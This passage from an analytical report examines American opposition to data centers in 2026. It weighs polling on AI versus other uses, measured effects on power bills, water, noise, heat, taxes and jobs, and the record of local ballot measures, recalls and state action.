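| Data centers for training AI models | 31% | 33% | −2 |

The 42 percent who support data centers for banking or streaming are a plurality, not a majority as ITIF says. Net support was still much higher for banking than for AI, by 20 points. The difference was 26 points among people who planned to vote Democratic in the midterms, whose net support was plus 14 for banking and minus 12 for AI. It was 13 points among Republican voters, who still supported AI data centers by 46 to 24 percent.

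It is unclear from the release whether Public First randomly assigned people to see different versions. If everyone saw all four items together, the contrast may have exaggerated the difference, because a person who sees "online banking" beside "train AI models" can easily tell what the pollster is comparing.

Respondents may also picture different buildings when asked about data centers for AI and for banking. As Masley notes, the largest new data centers are mostly for AI, so someone worried about water could reasonably prefer one for banking. An AI laboratory, however, is an office that doesn't need a gas turbine or millions of gallons of water, and its net support was still 13 points lower than the banking data center's. Some of this gap reflects weak support for offices, since an ordinary office complex in the respondent's own community scored only plus 10. But the AI office scored lower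 than that, even though Americans usually like projects better when they are elsewhere in the country. The word "AI" seems to put some people off even when the building is harmless.

Location also affects support. Public First's four items were about building in America, but most of the fights are over projects close to home. Net support was minus 2 for data centers for training AI nationally and minus 20 for a data center of no stated purpose in the respondent's own community. Support was therefore about 18 points lower for the local project, a difference nearly as large as that between banking and AI as the purpose. The comparison is rough because the two questions also differ on purpose, but the result is hard to explain if people object only to AI.

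This also helps explain why Change Research found that mentioning AI barely affected opposition to a local data center. Neither version in that test gave the data center a harmless purpose, and many people who read only "data center" probably thought of AI anyway.

### Views of AI and views of data centers

Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), a set of slides from the same August poll, reports that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers. These people are also more pessimistic about other kinds of development, but the gap between them and everyone else is much wider for data centers, so the link probably doesn't just reflect general pessimism.

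The same slides show that resources were the top worry, especially among people inclined to oppose a data center. When respondents had to choose between designs, water use mattered most, ahead of permanent jobs. Seb Wride, the firm's head of research, said the opposition went beyond water and energy and reflected growing concern about AI in general. His data are equally consistent with the possibility that disliking AI makes people quicker to believe the worst about water.

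In Texas, opposition to data centers and negative views of AI also line up closely by place and party. Henson (2026), in *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI*, reports a June poll in which 62 percent of rural Texans opposed a data center in their community and 55 percent expected AI to harm the economy. Among urban Texans, the figures were 45 and 36 percent. These group averages don't show that the same people held both views. Rural Texans had also heard more about data centers, and much of the state's recent fighting over them was in rural areas, so the pattern would also fit Rabb's emphasis on local stakes.

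The best evidence against AI as the main cause is *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It compares a survey from February and March with one of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area rose from 49 to 61 percent, but the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years did not change significantly (42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer). In both surveys, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

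A growing dislike of AI therefore can't explain that 12-point rise, but an existing dislike still could if more people had come to connect data centers with AI in those months. For example, someone who had distrusted AI for years might have learned only in April that the data center in the news was for training it.

Annenberg also found that using AI made little difference to opposition:

| AI use in the past month | Expect AI to harm the country | Oppose local data centers |
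|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

Heavy users were 25 points less likely than nonusers to expect harm from AI, but only 4 points less likely to oppose a data center. This rules out a very strong link between the two attitudes, but not a substantial one. If 80 percent of people who expect harm from AI opposed a local data center, compared with 50 percent of everyone else, opposition would be about 66 percent among nonusers and 59 percent among heavy users, a gap of 7 or 8 points. The survey can't reliably distinguish that gap from the 4 points it found, because with roughly 280 nonusers and 450 heavy users, the margin of error on the gap is more than 7 points.

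Heavy users may also have their own reasons to oppose a data center. They expect AI to do less harm to the country, but Annenberg's analysts say this optimism does not extend to privacy and jobs. Some may want to use AI without living next to a data center.

### Which promises raise support

If people object to AI itself, safety rules should win some of them over. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors regulation of advanced AI, tested this in June with 1,007 likely voters (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). With no AI-specific rules, 21 percent would allow a data center in their community and 57 percent would keep it out. With safety guardrails, 47 percent would allow it and 38 percent would keep it out, a 45-point rise in net support. The institute calls this majority support, but 47 percent is a plurality.

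That evidence for Mowshowitz looks weaker alongside what other sponsors found. Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, reported net support of minus 16 for data centers running on fossil fuels and plus 25 for those running on clean energy, a difference of 41 points. Global Strategy Group's *New Poll Results* (2026), a memo for the climate coalition America Is All In, found people receptive to local data centers that run on wind and solar power. The Rainey Center told voters that many data centers reuse the same water for up to ten years, and 37 percent said this made them more supportive, while 6 percent said it made them less supportive.

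Each sponsor found that its preferred remedy works. People probably like almost any improvement a pollster offers them, so these polls can't show which problem respondents had in mind. Some of the numbers are also easy to misread. The Rainey Center describes its result as a 31-point shift, but it measures how many people said they felt more favorable. That includes anyone who went from hating data centers to merely disliking them. Masley cited the result as strong evidence for his view, then retracted the point.

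Another way to test motives is to offer money, since people who fear higher bills should accept a large enough payment, while people who object to AI on principle should refuse any amount. In its June survey, the University of Virginia asked 2,642 people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent would accept only a rebate of more than $1 million. The median rose with income, from $10,000 for households earning less than $75,000 to $50,000 for those earning more than $150,000. This pattern fits a material motive, because richer people often own more expensive homes and a given sum means less to them.

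The UVA National Security Data and Policy Institute calculates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. Since $10,000 is the median amount that people who didn't already support the project would accept, the payment would win over only about half of them. In Heatmap's October survey, a majority of voters said no amount would be enough. The results may differ because the Virginia question described a company negotiating a deal with local government, which could have made the offer seem more trustworthy, or because opinion had hardened by the fall.

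A refusal still doesn't show whether somebody objects to AI, because a person worried about a child's asthma might also turn down $1 million. The institute has also run an experiment that randomly assigned people to one of four conditions to study which local investments they prefer. Asking the same people about AI would show whether those who distrust it are harder to win over with an investment such as a new school.

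### How the findings fit together

Several of these findings seem to conflict but can all be true, because the studies measured different things. Gallup and the Reddit study looked for people's reasons for objecting, which are mostly about resources. Public First looked for attitudes associated with opposition, and views of AI are one of them. Annenberg looked at what changed over a few months, and views of AI didn't change.

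Suppose, for example, that 40 percent of Americans have a negative view of AI. In the spring, 65 percent of them oppose a local data center, compared with 38 percent of everyone else, so overall opposition is 49 percent. Over the next few months, news of proposals and power bills raises opposition by 12 points in both groups, to 77 and 50 percent. Overall opposition is now 61 percent, as in Annenberg's summer survey. Views of AI have not changed, and people who dislike it are still 27 points more opposed. In this example, local events cause the rise in opposition, although dislike of AI affects its level.

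The same totals would also result if opposition stayed at 38 percent among people without a negative view of AI and rose from 65 to about 95 percent among those with one. In that case, the new opponents would be people who already disliked AI, and Vila would be largely right. Annenberg could distinguish between the two explanations by breaking down the results of both its surveys by respondents' views of AI.

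The Harvard and Virginia findings are harder to reconcile. Ansolabehere thinks people judge data centers by the same criteria as factories, while the National Security Institute thinks they use different criteria. Support changed between the two surveys, but that doesn't by itself mean people changed how they decide. The Harvard study didn't include AI among its factors, and the Virginia experiment changed too many features at once, so neither can refute the other.

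Many people also have both kinds of motive. In WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026), Sharmin Hossain, a protester in Philadelphia, said she was worried about water, electricity costs and the climate, and also that technology companies were expanding surveillance. A survey that allowed her only one answer would have recorded only one kind of motive.

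### An experiment that could settle it

A better study would describe the same data center to everyone and randomly change one feature at a time. German researchers did something close to this in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, which used a conjoint experiment, in which people evaluate hypothetical projects with randomly varied features. Germans strongly preferred data centers run by German or European firms to those run by American or Chinese ones, and the effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. Ownership evidently can matter a great deal, at least when the owner is foreign.

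An American version could describe a 100-megawatt data center and vary three things: whether it stores bank records or trains AI, whether a famous technology company or a little-known local firm owns it, and whether it is quiet, uses little water and has no effect on bills, or is noisy, uses a lot of water and raises bills. If people object mainly to local effects, opposition should fall sharply for the data center with few of them, whatever it is for. If they object mainly to AI, opposition should fall when the same building stores bank records. The study could also place the project two miles away for half the respondents and in another state for the rest, since someone who wants to stop AI should oppose it in both places.

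A sample of 3,200 people, the size of Virginia's June survey, would be enough for the study. Each feature divides the whole sample in half, and about 1,600 people in each half are enough to detect a 5-point difference reliably. Testing whether one feature changes the effect of another would take several times as many people.

The main difficulty is that respondents may not believe the clean data center is clean. They would then go on opposing it, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the local effects don't matter. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, whose interviewees answered promises about cooling, taxes and jobs alike with "I don't believe them." The survey would have to ask what people thought the project would do to their water and bills.

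To explain the rise in opposition, researchers would also need to follow the same people over time, both in places where a developer later announces a project and in similar places where none does. The people who decide these disputes aren't a random sample of the public, so residents who had signed a petition or spoken at a hearing might well respond differently to the same eight versions than people in a national survey.

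## Measured effects on electricity bills, water, noise and local budgets

Rabb's explanation holds only if data centers do real harm to the people around them, and to all of them at once. Opponents are right about some of these harms. Data centers have raised power prices in the Mid-Atlantic since 2025, though they probably lowered prices slightly across the country before that. They can take a large share of a small city's water, and some are loud enough to keep neighbors awake. But some of these effects reach far more people than others.

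### How a data center changes other people's bills

A utility has large fixed costs, such as wires and substations, which it recovers from all its customers. Suppose these costs are $1 billion a year and the utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so customers pay $100 per megawatt-hour toward them. A data center then buys another 2 million megawatt-hours, and serving it adds $50 million a year to the fixed costs. The fixed cost per megawatt-hour falls to $87.50, and everyone's rates can come down. If the data center instead required $400 million a year in new equipment, the fixed cost per megawatt-hour would rise to about $117.

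Rate design determines who pays for that equipment. State regulators can make the data center pay for its own connection and impose terms like those in Michigan's tariff. Without such protections, other customers may pay for a substation that a developer asked for and never used. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 38 special tariffs for very large customers since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. Regulators haven't yet tested many of these protections at scale.

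A data center can also raise the market price of power. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions for capacity, meaning a power plant's promise to be available when demand peaks. The most expensive plant that PJM needs sets the price for all of them. Suppose a region needs 100 units of capacity at $30 each, and a new customer who needs 10 more pushes the price to $60. Although the new customer pays the full market price of $600 for its own capacity, everyone else's total rises from $3,000 to $6,000.

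In that example, other people's costs double even though the newcomer receives no subsidy, which is why the two sides of this debate often argue about different things. Beer and colleagues at the consultancy E3 reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the report and reviewed it before publication. The finding may well be correct, but it doesn't rule out higher bills for other customers. E3 itself explains in the report that growing demand can raise wholesale prices for all customers.

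### Prices up to 2024

The best national evidence favors the industry. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that each 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered average residential electricity prices by about 0.4 percent between 2015 and 2024. Developers look for cheap power, so simply comparing prices across areas would overstate data centers' benefit. To address this, the study uses an instrumental variable, a factor that affects where data centers are built but should not otherwise affect electricity prices. It attributes the fall in prices to economies of scale, as in the $87.50 example, and warns that supply shortages could reverse it.

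In a working paper, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology compared counties before and after a data center opened with counties that had none. By contrast, they found that residential electricity prices rose by 3.6 percent and industrial prices by 6.6 percent, but only in counties that share a utility with few other counties. The typical data center drew 10 megawatts, and the researchers could not rule out that data centers chose places that were already growing. Prices can rise in a few small utility territories while the national average falls slightly.

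Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2025, average electricity prices generally fell in the states where electricity demand grew most, except in the PJM grid region. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that data centers were not the main reason for higher bills across the country. California and New York had some of the largest price increases while their demand shrank.

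### Prices in PJM since 2025

PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day to $269.92 for the year that began in June 2025. E3, a consultancy working for the industry, attributes about half the increase to growing demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to changes such as new market rules and plant retirements. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction, but its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) reaches a similar figure by another method. It calculates that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the charges from the last four auctions.

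PJM buys capacity in advance, so it has to rely on forecasts of demand. Utility Dive reports that data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction, including about $6.2 billion for data centers that had not been built. If SemiAnalysis is right that many proposals are speculative, households could pay for capacity to serve data centers that never open.

The opposite risk is a shortage. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* reports that the December auction left the region 6,517 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, and attributes the shortfall to surging data center demand and supply chain problems. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, written for New Jersey's utility regulator by Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), cites a forecast that summer peak demand will grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030.

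The monitor's figures allow a rough estimate for one household. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, of which $11.11 was the effect of data centers on capacity charges. The average American household uses 10.791 megawatt-hours a year:

$11.11 × 10.791 = about $120 a year, or $10 a month

An increase of this size, $10 a month, halved support for a local data center in POLITICO's January poll. The estimate assumes that utilities pass the cost on equally for every megawatt-hour, but they usually allocate capacity costs according to demand at peak times. A household that runs its air conditioner on hot evenings may therefore pay more than the estimate, and a factory with steady demand may pay less.

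The $11.11 excludes any effect of data centers on energy prices or transmission costs (Utility Dive, 2026), so the true figure is probably higher. But the total wholesale cost rose by $38.34 from the first half of 2025, and most of that was energy. The whole increase would come to about $34 a month for the same household. People in Maryland or Pennsylvania who blame data centers for higher bills are therefore right, but they may overestimate how much of the increase data centers caused.

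*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if developers built 371 announced projects in Texas by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $177 a year at average American use. About two-thirds of the increase came from wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges. Building new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents. The model assumes 38.9 gigawatts of new data centers, many of which may never open.

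The timing partly supports the view that power prices drive opposition. PJM's new capacity charges took effect in June 2025, and Change Research found that voters turned against local data centers sometime between March and December that year. But the poll was national, and most Americans live outside PJM. If higher bills caused the change, opposition should have risen faster inside PJM than elsewhere. A poll with enough respondents could test this.

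### Water on site and at the power plant

Thermoelectric power plants account for about 41 percent of American water withdrawals, according to Scott. That figure can't be compared directly with the water a data center evaporates, because many power plants return most of what they withdraw to the river. Data centers that cool by evaporation lose most of the water they take in.

The best-known case of heavy water use is in The Dalles, Oregon, where Google opened the first hyperscale data center in 2006. Google used about 355 million gallons there in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. The city had gone to court to keep the figure from *The Oregonian*. Residents of a small city can reasonably worry about a customer that large, especially when officials won't disclose how much water it uses.

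Still, 355 million gallons a year is just under a million a day, about a fifth of the 5 million that Scott gives for a hyperscale site, so a standard figure is a poor guide to how much a particular site uses. The far larger Stratos campus is supposed to stay under 900,000 gallons a day, which is about what 3,000 households use by Scott's figures. The county has only about 58,000 people.

Bryce reports that Microsoft is designing some new data centers to need no more cooling water after an initial fill. But generating their electricity may still require water. A gas plant with cooling towers typically evaporates around 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, so powering a 100-megawatt data center would evaporate about 480,000 gallons a day (2,400 megawatt-hours × 200). Wind and solar farms would use almost none. The plant may be in another county or state, where the people who share its water had no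 vote on the data center.

The local effect also depends on how much water a place has. One in five American data centers is in a watershed under moderate to high stress from drought and other causes, Scott reports. In May, Tucson, a desert city already suspicious of Project Blue's developer, revoked a construction water meter for the project because a contractor had taken two acre-feet of city water without permission. That is about 650,000 gallons, which a data center using 5 million gallons a day would use in just over three hours.

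Water fits Rabb's argument better than electricity does, because a water system often covers roughly the area that a city council governs. If the council refuses to supply a data center, its own voters get the benefit.

### Noise, exhaust and heat

A television reporter measured 93 decibels at a CloudHQ data center in Ashburn, Virginia, and Bryce compares this with the 85 decibels at which the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends hearing protection. He doesn't say how far from the building the reporter stood, which matters because sound from a single source in open air drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the reporter was 50 feet away, the level would be about 73 decibels at 500 feet, the distance between the proposed Monterey Park data center and the nearest homes, and below 40 at five miles, where some people in Ashburn also complained.

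Protecting sleep also requires a much lower noise limit than protecting hearing. The World Health Organization's European guideline for noise outside homes at night is 40 decibels. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, residents near a Microsoft data center told reporters of headaches and of running box fans at night to cover the sound. Their complaints are believable even without a reading of 93 decibels. A constant low hum travels well through walls, and the simple distance rule can be wrong because of walls, terrain and wind. A reading at a bedroom window would therefore be much more useful than one at the fence.

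Exhaust also depends on how the site gets its power. Federal air rules have long allowed operators to run an emergency diesel generator for up to 100 hours a year (about 1 percent of the time) for testing and maintenance, and for as long as necessary in an emergency. Neighbors can still get a lot of exhaust on test days, since a large campus may have dozens of generators, but gas turbines that run all the time are a much larger source. The fights over turbines, as at Project Jupiter in New Mexico, are therefore about more serious pollution than the fights over backup power.

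Opponents' weakest argument at most sites is about heat. Bryce toned down his April passage on heat islands because Masley objected to the preprint it cited. Any study of this kind has to separate the heat given off by the machines from the effect of replacing a field with roofs and asphalt, which a warehouse would also have.

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat. A hundred megawatts of heat spread over one square mile is about 39 watts per square meter, roughly a fifth of sunlight averaged over day and night. Spread over a circle five miles in radius, it is half a watt per square meter, or about a quarter of 1 percent of sunlight. The area right beside an ordinary hyperscale site could be noticeably warmer, but the site is very unlikely to heat a whole town.

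Stratos would differ because its nine gigawatts, spread over the remaining 20,000 acres or so, would come to about 111 watts per square meter. That is more than half of average sunlight, not counting waste heat from power plants on the site. Wind would carry much of the heat away, so the temperature rise can't be calculated from this figure alone. But worry about local heating is reasonable for a campus of that size, even if it is exaggerated for a 100-megawatt building.

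### Tax revenue and jobs

Data centers produced an estimated $733 million in tax revenue for Loudoun County, Virginia, in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Scott, who cites Virginia's governor at the time. That was roughly $1,740 for each of the county's approximately 421,000 residents. Few other land uses bring in nearly as much, but most counties could not expect to attract as many data centers as Loudoun has.

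The state bears part of the cost. Virginia exempted data centers from nearly $1 billion in sales tax, or about $115 for each Virginian. Loudoun residents gained far more than they lost, while people in a county with no data centers lost state revenue and got little in return. Some companies would have built elsewhere without the exemption, so the state did not lose the full amount, but nobody knows how many companies that applies to. Texas reportedly spent $1 billion on its own subsidies in 2025.

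The case for data centers as employers is weaker. At OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, about 1,500 people were building the first data center, which will need about 100 full-time employees. Bryce, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, compares the data center with a local cheese-packaging plant that expected to employ 500 people in less than a third of the space, or about 17 times as many jobs per square foot.

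Industry job totals are higher because they include construction and suppliers. The Northern Virginia Technology Council, a trade group, credited data centers with 78,140 jobs in Virginia in 2023, but only 17,900 of those were in operations. The sales tax exemption works out to about $55,000 a year per operations job, or less than $13,000 per job if all the jobs are counted. The right figure depends mostly on how many of the construction workers and suppliers would have found work without the data centers.

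Data center construction can provide steady work, so opponents are too quick to dismiss the jobs as temporary. One building takes a year or two, but an electrician can go from one to the next as long as someone in the region keeps building. The Daily Record (2026) reported that membership of IBEW Local 24, a Maryland electricians' union, grew from 1,820 to 3,300 in five years, and that 800 of its members were working on data centers in the state. But the workers may live outside the county that hosts the data center, so few of these jobs may go to its residents.

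Maryland Tech Council, the trade group that opposed Harford's ban, estimates in *Data Centers Can Accelerate Maryland’s Job Growth and Bridge State’s Budget Gap* (2025) that a typical project generates 5,000 direct and indirect jobs and $18 million in tax revenue during construction. State legislators overrode a veto to require an independent study of data centers' environmental, energy and economic effects. The law, Maryland General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report* (2025), set a deadline of September 1, 2026. Three weeks after that date, Governor Wes Moore announced plans to seek repeal of the state's 2020 sales tax exemption for data centers, according to Ramirez (2026), in *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development*.

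### Who bears each effect

| Effect | Who bears or receives it | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capacity prices | Everyone on the regional grid | Well established in PJM since 2025 |
| Cost of grid upgrades | Customers of one utility, or the data center itself | Depends on the contract |
| Water use on site | Everyone on one water system | Large at some sites, tiny at others |
| Noise | People living near the site | Real at some sites, with few careful measurements |
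| Generator exhaust | Mainly people living near the site | Limited for backup power, greater for turbines that run constantly |
| Heat | The site and its immediate surroundings | Mostly feared, except perhaps at the largest campuses |
| Local tax revenue | Residents of the host county or city | Very large in Loudoun |
| Tax exemptions | Taxpayers across the state | Large, but partly offset by projects they attract |

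Rabb is right that many of the harms are material, but he combines effects that fall on different groups. In Monterey Park, 88 percent of voters supported a ban. Noise in their own homes can't explain a majority that large, because the area within half a mile of the data center is only about a tenth of the city, and most of those voters would probably never have heard it. They may have voted out of concern for their neighbors, or because of water, or because they dislike AI.

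Higher electricity prices harm almost everyone, but they give a county little reason to refuse a data center. The monitor's $11.11 comes to about $9 billion a year across PJM, whose auctions assumed roughly 8,000 megawatts of data centers. That is about $113 million a year for every 100 megawatts, or $1.70 for each of the region's roughly 67 million people, wherever the data center is built. An additional data center may cost more than the average one when supply is tight, but even several times $1.70 is a small amount. The local taxes from a project could easily be worth more than that to the county that accepts it.

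Harford County's ban alone does almost nothing to lower residents' electricity bills. *Immediate action needed to protect customers from data center-driven costs*, from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, warns that customers in the state will pay well over $2 billion, $1.6 billion of it within ten years, and a county zoning rule can't exempt anyone from that. Only a utility commission, a state legislature, or PJM and its federal regulator can change how the region divides these costs. The people who benefit most from a county's restrictions are those living near a proposed site, because the county can keep a data center away from their street or well.

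## Elections, ballot measures and state laws

Ballot measures test opinion differently from polls because voters have to choose yes or no and often have to live with the result. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents won all but one, losing in Harwood, North Dakota.

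About a third of the 41 ballot measures that CNBC describes as restrictions would have allowed or endorsed data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that favored them. The 27 included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of these 40 results were advisory, including all seven in Illinois, so opponents of data centers won 31 binding votes.

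The 27 approvals are the more impressive part of the record because voters who are unsure about a ballot question often vote no. That tendency helps data center opponents defeat a rezoning but makes it harder for them to pass a ban.

### The margins in Republican and Democratic places

Across all 41 measures, 77 percent of voters sided against data centers, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures, and The Highland County Press gives some of the margins there in its article *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) gives the Illinois figures, and *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026) gives those for Janesville.

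| Place | Question | Vote against data centers or for limits | County's choice for president in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry, Ohio | Require financial guarantees from data centers that take tax incentives | More than 87% | Trump |
| Chouteau Township, Illinois | Support data center development (advisory) | 83% | Trump |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Rezone four parcels for a data center | About 80% | Trump |
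| Joliet, Illinois | Approve data centers for AI (advisory) | Nearly 80% | Harris |
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban data centers | About 67% | Trump |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Require a public vote on projects above $450 million at one site | 63% | Harris |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Require extra review of large industrial projects | 24% | Trump |

Wilmington gives unusually good evidence that Republicans oppose data centers. Eighty percent of voters rejected the rezonings there, and Trump won about three-quarters of the vote in the surrounding county in 2024. Cities are often less Republican than the countryside around them, but even if only two-thirds of the people who voted on the rezonings were Republicans, at least 70 percent of those Republicans must have voted no. The evidence from Monterey Park is weaker because most politicians and voters there are Democrats.

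The measures with the narrowest support covered more than data centers. Janesville's applies to any large project on a former General Motors site, and Harwood's would have applied to all large industrial projects. In April, about 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a similarly broad measure. Most questions about data centers alone drew larger majorities, and in August 87 percent of voters in Wrightstown, Wisconsin, opposed data centers in an advisory vote. This pattern counts against Mowshowitz's view that people mainly object to building anything. But business groups also campaigned hard against the Janesville measure, arguing it would scare off investors from a site that already needs a $30 million cleanup, so its breadth may not be the only reason for the smaller margin.

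### How a question gets on the ballot

Opponents usually put data center measures on the ballot. In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) counted 38 measures for the year. Of these, 31 had qualified through citizen petitions, and governments had referred the other seven.

In Wilmington, for example, residents petitioned to overturn the rezonings, although the Highland County Press writes that city leaders asked voters for them. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35 percent of the city's turnout in the last election for governor. They filed 1,529, nearly half of that turnout, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. A large victory is not surprising after such a successful petition drive.

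Weaker campaigns often don't reach the ballot. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected a petition because it lacked legal descriptions of the properties. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a data center's tax incentives. A court in Frederick County, Maryland, ruled similarly. None of these campaigns appears in the record of 40 wins and one loss.

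The 41 places are unrepresentative because of how they were selected, but that may not have changed the results much. Among people who took a side, opposition to a local data center was 62 percent in Rasmussen's November poll and 83 percent in the October poll that CNBC reported. The 77 percent in the actual votes falls between those two figures.

A lopsided record is also what one would expect from opinion at this level. If opposition averaged 72 percent, as in Gallup's March poll, and varied among towns with a standard deviation of 12 points, about 97 percent of towns would have a majority against data centers. Opponents won 98 percent of the November measures. (The 12 points are a guess, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact figure.)

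Measures that governments placed on the ballot are a partial check on selection bias, because opponents did not have to collect signatures for them. Voters sided against data centers on all seven that Byrne counted. For example, voters in Boulder City, Nevada, rejected allowing data centers on a particular area of land. Voters in Monterey Park approved a ban, though the council there already sided with opponents.

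### Why Harwood was different

Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, a city of about 940 residents, rejected an amendment by 325 votes to 105. It would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). It would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital was already building there. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the amendment, disputed that the vote was simply a referendum on data centers.

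The campaign for the amendment began with concerns like those Rabb describes. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* that Michael Swartz, the software developer who led the campaign, was worried about noise near an elementary school. Swartz says residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began in September 2025. The mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company that July.

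Swartz's group, Voices of Harwood, had volunteers and a concrete goal but lost three to one. Its supporters told the Minot Daily News, in *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), that a campaign against the measure played a major role. That may be true, but business groups also campaigned in Janesville and lost. The timing could matter more, because stricter rules for the next project offer little relief to neighbors of a data center already under construction, and a town may not want to discourage other employers. Mandan, another North Dakota city, was due to vote in December on the much more direct question of whether to prohibit data centers.

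### Port Washington's rule and the campus it didn't stop

Port Washington, north of Milwaukee, is the site of a $15 billion data center campus for Oracle. A local group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, collected about 1,000 signatures to put a measure on the April ballot, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). The measure passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371.

Port Washington's measure concerns tax incremental districts, a common way for American cities to subsidize development. The city pays for roads, sewers or other costs of a project, then recovers the money from the growth in property taxes inside the district. Until it recovers its costs, that extra tax revenue doesn't go to schools or the general budget. Port Washington now needs voter approval for any district with a base value or project costs of $10 million or more.

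A regional chamber of commerce group sued to block the new rule. In October a judge sided with the city and the residents (Miston, 2026, *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance*). The rule stands, "at least for now" (Gaul, 2026, *Residents weigh in after Ozaukee judge dismisses challenge*).

In September, a judge dismissed a separate lawsuit that opponents had brought against the campus's own incentives (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*), and construction continued. Port Washington voters gained power over future subsidies but not over the project that had angered them. Opponents of Stratos in Box Elder County, Utah, ended the year in a similar position.

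### Officials who lost their seats

In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, a small city south of St. Louis, voted out four council members about a week after the council approved a $6 billion data center. Opponents then petitioned to recall the mayor and three of the remaining councilmen. In June the council voted 4–3 against holding the recall elections (Carbery, *Festus City Council derails recalls*). Residents sued, but a judge dismissed the case on August 31 (Carbery, *Festus council recall suit dismissed*).

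Voters elsewhere did hold recalls. In Piqua, they removed the mayor, the vice-mayor and a third commissioner, who had approved a data center for Meta the previous November. In another Missouri case, Tom's Hardware's *Almost 70% of voters in Missouri city vote to recall council member* reported that the recalled member had supported tax breaks for a data center. He objected that disagreement over one issue should not be enough to unseat him.

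These results are good evidence that some voters care enough about data centers to remove an official over them. A recall usually follows a specific decision, so it is easier to interpret than an ordinary election. Recalls and council races also let Republican voters punish a Republican official without helping a Democrat, as the June primaries did in Box Elder County. But people organize recalls only where they are already angry, so the results in Piqua and Festus don't show how often officials lose their seats because they voted for a data center.

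### Ohio's constitutional amendment

Opponents in Ohio also proposed a state constitutional amendment to ban data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, a quarter of what a typical hyperscale site draws. The attorney general cleared it for signature gathering on March 26, and organizers had until July 1 to collect 413,487 valid signatures, or more than 4,000 a day. The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026) reported that the campaign group Conserve Ohio acknowledged in June that it had fallen short. The group said "We will not be stopping" in News and Sentinel's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* (2026), and it now hopes to reach the 2027 ballot.

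The failure reflects the difficulty of a statewide petition more than opinion in Ohio. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In November, nine Ohio communities passed local initiatives modeled on the amendment.

The campaign has more time for its second attempt but also needs more signatures. Ohio sets the requirement at 10 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. The November election showed how unpopular data centers are in Ohio, but it also raised that requirement. Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reports that turnout was a record. If 5 million people voted, for example, the campaign would need 500,000 signatures.

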